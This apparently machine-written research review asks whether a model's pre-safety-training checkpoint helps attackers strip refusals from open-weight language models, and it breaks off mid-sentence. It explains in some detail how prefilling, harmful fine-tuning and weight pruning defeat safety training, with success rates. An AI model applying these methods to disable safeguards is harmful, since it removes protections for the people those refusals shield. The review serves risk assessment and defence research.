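# Does access to the model before safety training make safeguards easier to undo?

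## Base models, safety training and what an attacker may hold

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some developers publish the weights, which lets anyone download, run and change the model. Such a model is called open-weight. Late in development, developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, and many also publish an earlier version without this training.

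The version of a model from before safety training could help someone who wants a model without refusals. It could also add almost nothing, because people already remove refusals from finished models without it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. So a successful attack by someone with both versions shows little about whether the earlier version helped, unless we also know how well the same person would have done with the finished model alone.

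### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict each token in a text, which is a word or fragment of a word, from the tokens before it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this pre-training for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on up to 100 billion more to teach them to handle long documents. The result is a base model. Casper and colleagues point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training, and that this knowledge is hard to remove with later training.

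A base model continues text, so when given a question it may answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Instruction tuning changes this. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to respond to instructions. Next is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank answers, a separate network learns to predict the rankings, and training shifts the model towards answers that this network scores highly. Direct preference optimization skips the separate network and trains the model directly on the comparisons. Olmo 3 also went through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. For its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the base model took about 47 days and all the later training took about 9.

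Safety training uses the same methods as instruction tuning on different examples, chiefly harmful requests paired with refusals. It need not be a separate stage. For the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues mixed about 90,000 safety prompts into the 2.27 million used in the supervised stage, and about 12,000 into the 200,000 used in the preference stage. Olmo 3 therefore never existed as a complete assistant that lacked only its refusals, and the last version without safety training on the main line of development is the base model. Anyone who compares that base model with the finished assistant sees the combined effects of instruction tuning and safety training, and has to find a way to separate them.

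All these later stages are fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. An attacker can also fine-tune a model with modest resources. A common way to reduce the resources needed is to train a low-rank update, usually by a method called LoRA. A weight matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves $W$ unchanged and learns a correction $BA$, where $B$ has 4,096 rows and only a few columns, and $A$ has a few rows and 4,096 columns. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as $W$. The model then runs with $W + BA$.

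Some developers also try to limit the knowledge a model contains. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) separates safeguards that align a model's behaviour, such as refusals, from safeguards that limit its dangerous capabilities. The second group consists of filtering, which takes hazardous documents out of the data before or during pre-training, and unlearning, which is later training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model that already contains it. A checkpoint from just before unlearning still contains that knowledge, whereas a base model trained on filtered data contains no more of it than the finished model does.

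The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* classes filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs as external safeguards, which a person running the weights can trivially disable. Access to an earlier checkpoint doesn't make these filters any easier to disable.

### Which versions developers publish

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some point in training. Developers often publish the base model alongside the finished one. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their finished versions. The models come from four developers and belong to the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus families. The OLMo and Apertus developers also released the checkpoints between the base and finished models, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces the release of checkpoints from every major stage of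 that model's training. Practice can differ within a family, as Qwen3 8B has a public base model but Qwen3 32B, according to Ettinger and colleagues, does not.

Companies mostly keep their unmitigated models, which follow instructions but have had no safety training, in-house. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, whose weights are not public, mentions a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards. It adds that outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

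The label "helpful-only" can mislead, because developers also use it for models whose safety training was later undone. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, made such a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to see what an attacker could do after release. They rewarded a nearly finished checkpoint for complying with unsafe requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) confirms that the company did not release its adversarially fine-tuned versions. This report calls such versions tampered models, because somebody changed the weights to make the safeguards fail. They show what an attacker might build from the finished model, so the comparison here groups them with attacks on finished models, not with true pre-safety models.

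Some public models are close to unmitigated. The Olmo 3 release includes a side branch, RL-Zero, in which Ettinger and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, on mathematics, code, instruction following and a general mix. They skipped the supervised and preference stages, which contained the safety prompts. However, RL-Zero is a small research model with far less assistant training than the main line.

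### What there is to undo

"Undoing a safeguard" covers at least three different jobs, and a pre-safety model helps with them to different degrees.

The most familiar way to undo safeguards is to stop the model from refusing requests. Safety training teaches the model to decline, but its weights still contain the knowledge and ability needed to answer, so the attacker only has to change the refusal behavior.

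A developer can also suppress a skill, so that the model performs badly instead of refusing. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. An attacker may not notice that such a model has a suppressed skill to restore. An earlier checkpoint would at least show how well the model used to perform.

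Recovering removed knowledge or data is potentially the hardest goal. If unlearning erased the material, changing the model's behavior won't bring it back, and the attacker must find the material elsewhere and train the model on it again. If unlearning only hid the material, the attacker needs to restore a suppressed skill. An attacker who has the model from before unlearning doesn't need to find out which happened. One would expect an old checkpoint to matter most for this goal, and results about refusals should not be applied to it without separate evidence.

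### Four cases of access

What an attacker holds can be sorted as follows.

- Only the safety-trained model, as with Qwen3 32B. The attacker must work on the finished weights.
- Only the base model. This happens when a developer publishes the base model and keeps the assistant behind a paid service, or when an attacker simply prefers to start from the base.
- Both. The attacker can start from either one, and can also compare them, by subtracting one set of weights from the other or by looking at how their outputs differ.
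- An unmitigated model, with or without the others. Outsiders would normally get one only through a leak, a theft or an unusual release.

The last case is almost trivial for the attacker, because an unmitigated model already follows instructions and has never learned to refuse. The model may still lack the knowledge the attacker wants, if the developer filtered the pre-training data, or it may not be capable enough for the task. If it is as capable as the finished model, the attacker doesn't need the finished model.

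A base model has no trained refusals either, but it is much less convenient because it hasn't been trained to answer requests. The attacker has to fine-tune it to do so, or write prompts that a useful answer would naturally continue, and the result may still be a worse assistant than the one the developer built with millions of examples. The gap is probably narrower than it used to be. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into the middle of Olmo 3's training, so even the base model has been trained on a good deal of text that resembles an assistant's answers.

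### Marginal value

When Wallace and colleagues assessed gpt-oss, they took into account how much harm its release would add beyond existing models. The same reasoning applies to a pre-safety model, with the safety-trained model as the baseline. Its marginal value is the additional harmfulness, retained capability or cost savings it offers an attacker who already has the safety-trained weights.

Let $H(a)$ be the harmfulness of the model that an attack $a$ produces. Let $A_S(c)$ be all attacks that use only the safety-trained model, cost at most $c$, and keep capability within an agreed margin of that model's. Let $A_{S+P}(c)$ be the same set once the attacker may also use the pre-safety model. Then, at budget $c$, the marginal value in harmfulness is

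$$V(c) = \max_{a \in A_{S+P}(c)} H(a) - \max_{a \in A_S(c)} H(a).$$

$V(c)$ cannot be negative, because an attacker who holds both models can always ignore one of them. If attacks from the base model do worse in an experiment than attacks from the finished model, that shows only that the base-model attacks tested were poor. $V(c)$ also has a ceiling. If attacks on the finished model that need few resources already produce nearly full compliance with little damage, the pre-safety model can add hardly any harmfulness and can only reduce the resources needed or the damage. Researchers can test only the attacks they know, so they underestimate both maxima, and the measured difference may be too high or too low.

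Casper and colleagues list tokens, training steps, compute and effort among the measures of what an attack requires, and these can give very different impressions. They note that even an attack needing thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Saving that much might matter to a hobbyist, but it would not matter to the adversary Wallace and colleagues assume, who has technical skill, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget, and lacks only the means to train such a model from scratch.

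### Scoring harm and capability together

The obvious way to score an attack is to count how often the model no longer refuses. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed why this overstates the harm. An earlier group had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating harmful questions into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce it, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their own benchmark has 313 forbidden prompts, and a second language model grades each answer:

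$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two terms are ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that complies but has no content. Searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by an average of 0.48 on the same scale, compared with human ratings of 1,361 answers, while the StrongREJECT grader overstated it by 0.01. Newer models have long since replaced the ones in that test, but the score is still widely used.

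Its weakness is that a convincing answer can be wrong. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered pre-training data, changed the grading instructions so that answers were scored on correctness. Other researchers measure ability separately, on questions with known answers. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained or instructed models to refuse harmless subjects such as school mathematics, broke the refusals with various prompts (jailbreaks), and checked the answers. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost, $(\text{before} - \text{after})/\text{before}$, and it reached 92% for some attacks even though the model no longer refused. More capable models lose much less, as *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found for recent Claude models. Both papers mainly study prompts rather than changed weights,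 but fine-tuning can damage a model too.

Dombrowski and colleagues combine the two quantities by multiplying the rate of compliance with dangerous requests by accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. A single score is convenient, but the test offers four options, so a model that complies with everything and guesses at random still scores about 0.25. It is safer to report both numbers, or to fix one and compare the other. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) does the latter, comparing StrongREJECT scores only among attacks that lower a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by at most a tenth.

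The choice of measurement matters especially for attacks that begin with a base model. Such a model may never refuse and still answer badly, so counting refusals would overstate how useful it is to an attacker. A capability test that requires formatted answers could miss some of the model's knowledge.

An experiment could answer the question by comparing two attackers with the same fixed budget. The first has only the weights of the safety-trained model and uses the best attack on that model. The second also has the pre-safety model. Access to the pre-safety model makes safeguards easier to undo if the second attacker can reach a higher StrongREJECT score while keeping the model equally capable, or can match the first attacker's score and capability with less money and effort.

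## How few output tokens safety training changes

A base model and the safety-trained model made from it respond very differently to a harmful request, but most of the difference can be in the first few tokens of the answer. Researchers find where the models differ by giving both the same request and partial answer, then comparing the probabilities each model assigns to the next token. They then extend the partial answer by one token and repeat the comparison.

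The usual measure is KL divergence. Let $p_S$ be the safety-trained model's probabilities and $p_B$ the base model's. For a request $x$ and the answer so far, $y_{<t}$, the divergence at position $t$ is a sum over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$D_t = \sum_v p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\ln \frac{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_B(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the next token either opens a refusal or doesn't. The safety-trained model gives a refusal opening a probability of 0.98, and the base model gives it 0.05. The divergence is

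$$0.98 \ln\frac{0.98}{0.05} + 0.02 \ln\frac{0.02}{0.95} \approx 2.84 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Later in the answer, some word has a probability of 0.52 in the safety-trained model and 0.50 in the base model, with the remainder going to everything else:

$$0.52 \ln\frac{0.52}{0.50} + 0.48 \ln\frac{0.48}{0.50} \approx 0.0008 \text{ nats}.$$

The divergence at the opening is about 3,500 times as large.

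The choice of partial answer matters a good deal. If researchers run both models over a harmful answer, a low divergence at position 20 means that, given the first 19 tokens, the safety-trained model would continue much as the base model would. A high divergence is harder to interpret, because KL divergence reflects every difference between the models, including tone and layout.

### The original finding

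In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the base models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained versions. They used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo to generate a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful instructions, then measured how much the next-token predictions of the two models in each pair diverged over those answers. The predictions diverged much more over the first few tokens than over the later ones, a pattern the researchers call shallow safety alignment.

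The divergence curve alone is weaker evidence than it looks because it also reflects instruction tuning, which produces stock openings too. In the same paper, the safety-trained Llama 2 model gave very high probability to phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" on harmless requests.

Qi and colleagues got more convincing evidence by supplying the opening themselves. The safety-trained models began most refusals with the same few phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat started with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions, and the safety-trained Gemma started with "I am unable" on 96.7%. The researchers wrote a refusal opening into the base model's answer and let the base model continue. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without the opening, and to between 2.1% and 16.4% with it, depending on the wording. For the Gemma base model, the rate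 fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Base models learn from ordinary text that someone who starts by declining rarely goes on to help.

When the researchers began Llama-2-7B-Chat's response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%. Anyone who runs the weights can carry out this prefilling attack, because they control the text that the model continues.

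Newer models show the same pattern. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a divergence of about 1.8 early in Llama 3.1 8B's answers and about 0.5 later. The paper's prefilling attacks succeeded 90.1% of the time against the safety-trained version of that model and 96.1% against Qwen3 8B. These are all small open-weight models, so the figures are weak evidence about the largest ones.

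### Why the change stays near the start

Qi and colleagues put the pattern down to the training data. People who write example answers don't naturally write one that begins to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal it almost never produces a harmful opening that the scoring could penalise. Nor does making a harmful answer unlikely require any change beyond its first token. The probability of a whole answer $h$ is

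$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1),$$

so if training drives the first factor to zero, the product is zero even when the second factor is still 1. Anyone who supplies $h_1$ gets the rest.

Bach and colleagues look for the cause in the training procedure. Training minimises a loss with one term per token, and the gradient of each term determines how far that token moves the weights. They argue that early terms produce stronger gradients because they depend on shorter chains of computation and because early tokens affect every later prediction. On this account, later positions receive too little signal and keep the base model's preferences. As a sign of this, they count "base-favored tokens", which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. In harmful contexts they found about 45 at the first positions and 35 from position 15 onwards, compared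 with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts.

I would not lean on this account very heavily if it stood alone.

Pre-training uses the same token-by-token loss, and base models learn to predict late tokens well, so position alone cannot explain why refusals in particular stay shallow. The token counts are also hard to interpret. Probabilities sum to one, so if the two models differ at all, the base model must assign some tokens a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. In this comparison, Bach and colleagues used the base model of Llama 3.1 but the safety-trained model of Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from the change of version.

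Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, instead tie the effect to what the base model can already predict. They assume that once the base model has seen enough of an answer, whether a refusal or a harmful one, it is almost certain of every following token. They call this autoregressive consistency. Formally, for every request and answer in the safety data and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ such that

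$$p_B(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c.$$

Their proof starts from the last step of the model's computation, which turns a score for each token into a probability. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores barely change the probabilities. With only two possible tokens, the slope of the probability $p$ with respect to its score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. For a full vocabulary, let $A_t$ be the matrix of all such slopes at position $t$. Lyu and colleagues show that the sum of its squared entries, $\|A_t\|_F^2$, is less than $2\epsilon$ at every position after $t_c$. If the scores change with the weights at a rate of at most $C$, the late probabilities change at a rate below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$.

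Late tokens therefore contribute little to the gradient, both in supervised fine-tuning and in direct preference optimization. A training step changes the opening of the answer and leaves the late predictions nearly where they were. The base model's near-certainty survives that step in a slightly weaker form, so the same reasoning covers the next step, and the next. After $K$ steps of size $\eta$, the late predictions have moved by at most $\varepsilon_2$, provided that

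$$\eta K G \le \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon + \varepsilon_2} - \sqrt{\epsilon}}{\alpha}.$$

Here $G$ is an upper limit on the size of the loss gradient, and $\alpha$ depends on $C$ and on how sharply the late probabilities can curve as the weights change. The left side is the farthest training could move the weights. So the theorem covers only training that moves them a limited distance, and longer or more forceful training could still change later tokens.

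The assumption of near-certainty is also much stronger than what Lyu and colleagues measured. They ran Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B over refusals and harmful answers to 256 instructions. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to about 0.5, which they describe as support for a "soft" version of the assumption. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound $2\epsilon$ equals 1, which every probability distribution satisfies. However, an average of 0.5 can include both near-certain tokens and much less certain ones, and the argument still works for the near-certain ones. The theorem thus gives a plausible reason why safety training tends to be shallow, but doesn't prove that it must be in real models.

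A token to which the base model assigns low probability should produce a strong gradient wherever it occurs in an answer. A developer could therefore extend the change beyond the first few tokens by training on answers that turn from harmful to safe partway through.

### Training for greater depth

Qi and colleagues had already tried this. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful instructions, and in half of the training cases the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text before switching to a refusal. This increased the divergence from the base model at later positions, as intended. They then attacked both the original and the deepened model by supplying text and by changing the weights. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after each attack.

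| What happened to the model | Original | Deepened |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless summaries | 23.4 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 55.2 |
| Fine-tuning to adopt an obedient persona | 79.5 | 53.9 |
| Fine-tuning to comply when a trigger phrase appears | 90.9 | 80.0 |

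Deep alignment nearly stopped prefilling attacks and accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning. It also helped against deliberate fine-tuning, but the model still gave harmful answers more than half the time. Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, says in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deep alignment is necessary for more robust defenses but not sufficient.

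A further experiment in the same paper suggests that much of the safeguard depends on the opening tokens. Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on harmful examples with a penalty for changing the model's predictions, strong on the first five tokens and weak afterwards. The rate of harmful answers was 4.6%, compared with 86.2% when the penalty was equally weak on all tokens. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could impose this penalty, but an attacker who has the weights would leave it out.

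Later attempts to make safety training change more output tokens were mostly tested less severely. Bach and colleagues trained models to suppress the tokens that the base model favors in harmful contexts. This cut the success rate of prefilling from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen2.5 7B. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless instructions, but did not report fine-tuning them on harmful ones, as an attacker would. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the training schedule for direct preference optimization. Average suppression of unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models resisted prefilling better.

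Safety training deepened from the start of the answer can still fail when harmful text is supplied later in the answer. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage at a random point after a refusal had begun. With passages of 25 to 100 tokens, a Llama 2 model deepened using Qi and colleagues' method gave harmful answers 18.4% to 34.3% of the time, compared with 3.8% to 20.9% when the same passages came at the start. Training on the inserted passages lowered the rate for insertions to between 2.7% and 5.9%. These tests also changed only the text, not the weights.

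Two methods from late 2026 use the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, rewarding them for identifying harmful intent, avoiding harmful content and reaching an answer consistent with their reasoning. The paper reports that divergence from the reasoning model just before this training stays high throughout the answer on safety data, but is low on general data. This comparison leaves out the instruction tuning that complicates the Llama 2 result. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of safe responses to the StrongREJECT prompts rose from 52% to 99% with training. The trained model's share was 100% when an automated jailbreak had rewritten the prompts. These tests used only prompts, so they don't show how the models would hold up if someone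 fine-tuned them on harmful examples.

The other method moves the safeguard without making it much deeper. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to assess the user's intent, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and then reply. The trained models' divergence from their starting models spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. The starting models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, were already safety-trained, so this divergence does not measure distance from a base model in the sense used here.

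Ma and colleagues also tested what happens when someone writes part of the model's output. They forced the model's decision to "refuse", then added the first tokens of a harmful reply. The trained Llama model resisted short additions but complied more often as the additions got longer, while the trained Qwen3 model did only slightly better than the untrained one. They state that their threat model excludes this kind of access and covers only what a user types. Anyone running open weights has this access and can also change the weights.

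### Whether the attacker needs the base model

Shallow alignment means that a safety-trained model can easily return to base behavior, but an attacker does not necessarily need the base model to make this happen. In the prefilling attacks, a few words were enough. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The predictions for the first few tokens changed most. The researchers used the base model to measure the alignment, but neither attack involved it.

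An attacker may not want to return a model all the way to its base behavior. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, fewer than the safety-trained model did after six updates. The Gemma base model gave harmful answers to 85.4%, compared with 81.6% for the fine-tuned model. These rates come from a GPT-4 grader that looked for harmful compliance, and they don't show how capable each model remained.

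Because safety training changes few output tokens, access to the base model is less useful for undoing it. The original Llama 2 model reached 88.9% on this measure after the full fine-tuning, so starting from the base model could have added at most 11.1 percentage points. It also could not have saved much compute, since six updates require little.

Unlike the finished model, the base model shows what the token probabilities were before safety training, and an attacker could use this by contrasting the two models' outputs. The comparison helps little when safety training changes only a few opening tokens, because anyone can see that the refusals begin with the same stock phrases. It could help more if safety training altered hundreds of positions in ways that are hard to guess. Fine-tuning on harmful examples left the attack on the more deeply aligned Llama 2 model 44.8 percentage points short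 of complete success, compared with 11.1 for the original. The base model might help an attacker close that gap, but so might more fine-tuning of the finished model, and Qi and colleagues did not compare the two. Deeper alignment could therefore make a model harder to attack while making its base model more useful to the attacker.

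## How small and how localized the change in the weights is

Safety training may change only the opening of an answer, but it could do so by changing few weights or many, because every token's probability depends on most of the model. An attacker who wants to edit the weights directly has to find which parts of the model produce refusals. Access to the pre-safety model helps this attacker substantially if finding those parts requires comparing the two models, but much less if the safety-trained model is enough.

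### Four meanings of "a small change"

Let $W_P$ be a weight matrix in the pre-safety model and $W_S$ the same matrix in the safety-trained model. The weight difference is $\Delta = W_S - W_P$. People call this difference small or localized in several senses, none of which implies the others.

The plainest sense is size. The Frobenius norm $\|\Delta\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and dividing it by $\|W_P\|_F$ shows how far training moved the matrix relative to where it began. A change is sparse if most entries stay exactly as they were. With $n$ entries in total and $\|\Delta\|_0$ of them nonzero, the sparsity is

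$$1 - \frac{\|\Delta\|_0}{n}.$$

A change $\Delta$ in the weights is low-rank if it acts along only a few independent directions. It can then be written as $\Delta = BA$, where $B$ has only a few columns, as in LoRA. The rank is the smallest number of columns $B$ can have.

Two examples show how these come apart:

$$\Delta_1 = 0.01\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta_2 = 0.01\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

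If the original entries are around 1, both changes are small, with norms of about 0.017 and 0.03. $\Delta_1$ changes only three of the nine entries, but its rank is 3, the highest possible. $\Delta_2$ changes every entry and has rank 1. Multiplying either by 1,000 makes it large without changing its sparsity or rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the equivalent of $\Delta_1$ changes 0.02% of the entries and still has full rank.

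Separability is a different sort of property. Let $H$ be a model's harmfulness and $U$ its usefulness on ordinary tasks. Refusals are separable if there is some matrix $R$ for which

$$H(W_S - R) \gg H(W_S) \quad\text{and}\quad U(W_S - R) \approx U(W_S).$$

Suppose a tiny model represents harmless requests as $(1,0)$ and harmful ones as $(1,1)$, and $W_S$ is the 2-by-2 identity matrix, whose first output means "answer" and second means "refuse". Setting the bottom-right weight to zero stops the refusals without changing the output for harmless requests. If some harmless requests were instead represented as $(1,2)$, any nonzero change $R$ to the weights would alter the output for at least some harmless requests.

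This last definition does not use $W_P$. Measuring the size, sparsity or rank of the change requires both models, but one can search for separable weights using only the safety-trained model.

### What a comparison of checkpoints shows

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after each stage of training. Direct preference optimization, which the paper counts as reinforcement learning, left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in Tulu 3 8B, an open model built on Llama 3.1, and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version. Across all the models, reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

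The sparse updates were not low-rank. In the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues report it, the average rank was at least 99.2% of the maximum, much as in $\Delta_1$. But rank counts every direction of change equally, no matter how small the change is. A much lower-rank update than the one training made might also have produced the same behavior. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Schulman that LoRA can match full training in reinforcement learning even at rank 1.

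Zhu and colleagues also showed that much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Developers commonly store weights in bfloat16, a format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.008. If training adds 0.001 to a weight of 1, the stored value stays at 1. Using a test designed for this format, they found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. When they raised the learning rate, which made each update larger, most of the sparsity disappeared.

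*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) tracked the weights of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model during reinforcement learning. At each step, over 99.4% of the weights changed in the full-precision copy that the training software keeps, but under 1% changed in the bfloat16 copy. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes this to the small learning rates that reinforcement learning needs to remain stable, which make most updates so small that rounding to bfloat16 removes them.

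Rounding is probably only part of the explanation, since tiny updates can add up in the full-precision copy until they are large enough to change the rounded weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 0.55 to 0.60, where 0 means no shared weights and 1 means identical sets. The overlap expected by chance was 0.37 to 0.47. So reinforcement learning does seem to change certain parts of a given model more than others. But these runs mostly taught mathematics and code, and they do not show that refusals depend on those parts.

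The sparsity is of limited use to an attacker. Nearly every weight differs between the base model and the finished one, because supervised fine-tuning comes between them. A checkpoint from just before preference training would narrow the search, but for Tulu 3 8B it would still leave about 1.5 billion changed weights, most of which may have nothing to do with refusing.

### Searching the safety-trained model alone

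Another approach is to ignore what training changed and look for the weights that the finished model uses when it refuses. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. Newer models have replaced those, so the numbers are of historical interest only, but later work still builds on the method.

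Wei and colleagues estimated how much the model's predictions would suffer if a given weight were zero. If $L$ is the loss on a set of example answers, the estimate for weight $W_{ij}$ is

$$I_{ij} = \left| W_{ij}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|,$$

averaged over the examples. They calculated it once for refusals and once for answers to ordinary instructions, then removed the weights that mattered for the refusals but not for the ordinary answers. Removing fewer than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally. They obtained similar results by removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in each matrix.

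Leaving out the comparison with ordinary answers badly damaged the model. When the researchers removed the weights with the highest refusal scores, accuracy fell to about 0.35, and removing just the most refusal-relevant direction lowered it to 0.38. The weights that matter most for refusing evidently also matter for writing coherent text. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer lacked certain refusal phrases. Souly and colleagues found that this kind of scoring overstates harm, so some of the answers counted in the 90% may be worthless.

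Wei and colleagues also tried protecting the refusal weights by freezing them while fine-tuning the model on ordinary instructions. With no weights frozen, fine-tuning on 100 examples raised the attack success rate to 94%. With 67% of the weights frozen, the rate still reached 89%. Fine-tuning apparently bypassed the refusals in another way. Changing the refusal weights was therefore sufficient to break the safeguard, but not necessary.

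None of this required the base model. The researchers mention it only in their impact statement, where they argue that publishing the method adds no risk because a Llama 2 base model without safeguards was already public.

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, used a similar idea to repair models that had lost their refusals through fine-tuning. Their "safety vector" is the safety-trained weights minus the weights of an unsafe model. They made the unsafe model by fine-tuning the safety-trained model on 500 harmful questions and answers, so this method also didn't need a checkpoint from before safety training.

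To isolate the part of the vector that concerns safety, they recorded the finished model's internal activations on harmful requests that it refused. They found the main directions of those activations, collected them as the columns of a matrix $U_r$, and kept only the part of the vector that lies along them:

$$\Delta_{\text{safe}}' = U_r U_r^\top \Delta_{\text{safe}}.$$

They then added a scaled version of this part to the damaged model. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B refused only 4% of the harmful requests in a standard set after learning to classify questions by topic from data that included some harmful examples. The repair raised refusals to 100%, while classification accuracy went from 0.63 to 0.64. A competing method that added a safety vector without this projection raised refusals to only 33% and cut accuracy to 0.25.

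In a second experiment, which bears more directly on separability, Zhou and colleagues trained the same Llama model further on jailbreak examples. This raised its refusal rate on that set from 87% to 98% but lowered its score on a test of following instructions from 81.7 to 35.0. When they added only the low-rank part of the resulting weight change to the original model, the refusal rate was again 98% and the instruction score was 81.9. At least for this change, the part that produced refusals was separable from the part that lowered the instruction score.

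The rank was lower in some matrices than in others. At one setting, two matrices in the same layer differed by more than 30 percentage points in the share of directions they kept, so at least one of them kept over 30%. The accompanying proof is also weaker than the experiments, because it assumes most of what it needs to prove, namely that the part of the vector that suppresses general abilities does not appear among the main directions.

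### The evidence against a separate safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, and they did use base models. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the base weights from the finished weights and extracted the $k$ directions along which the weights had changed most. These directions span a subspace, the set of all their combinations. To target safety more directly, they also fine-tuned each base model on examples labeled safe and analyzed the resulting change in the same way.

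They then fine-tuned the finished models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. If the subspace really contained safety, the harmful update should lie in it more than the mathematics update does. For an update $\Delta_T$ and a matrix $P_k$ that keeps only the part inside the subspace, the share of the update inside is

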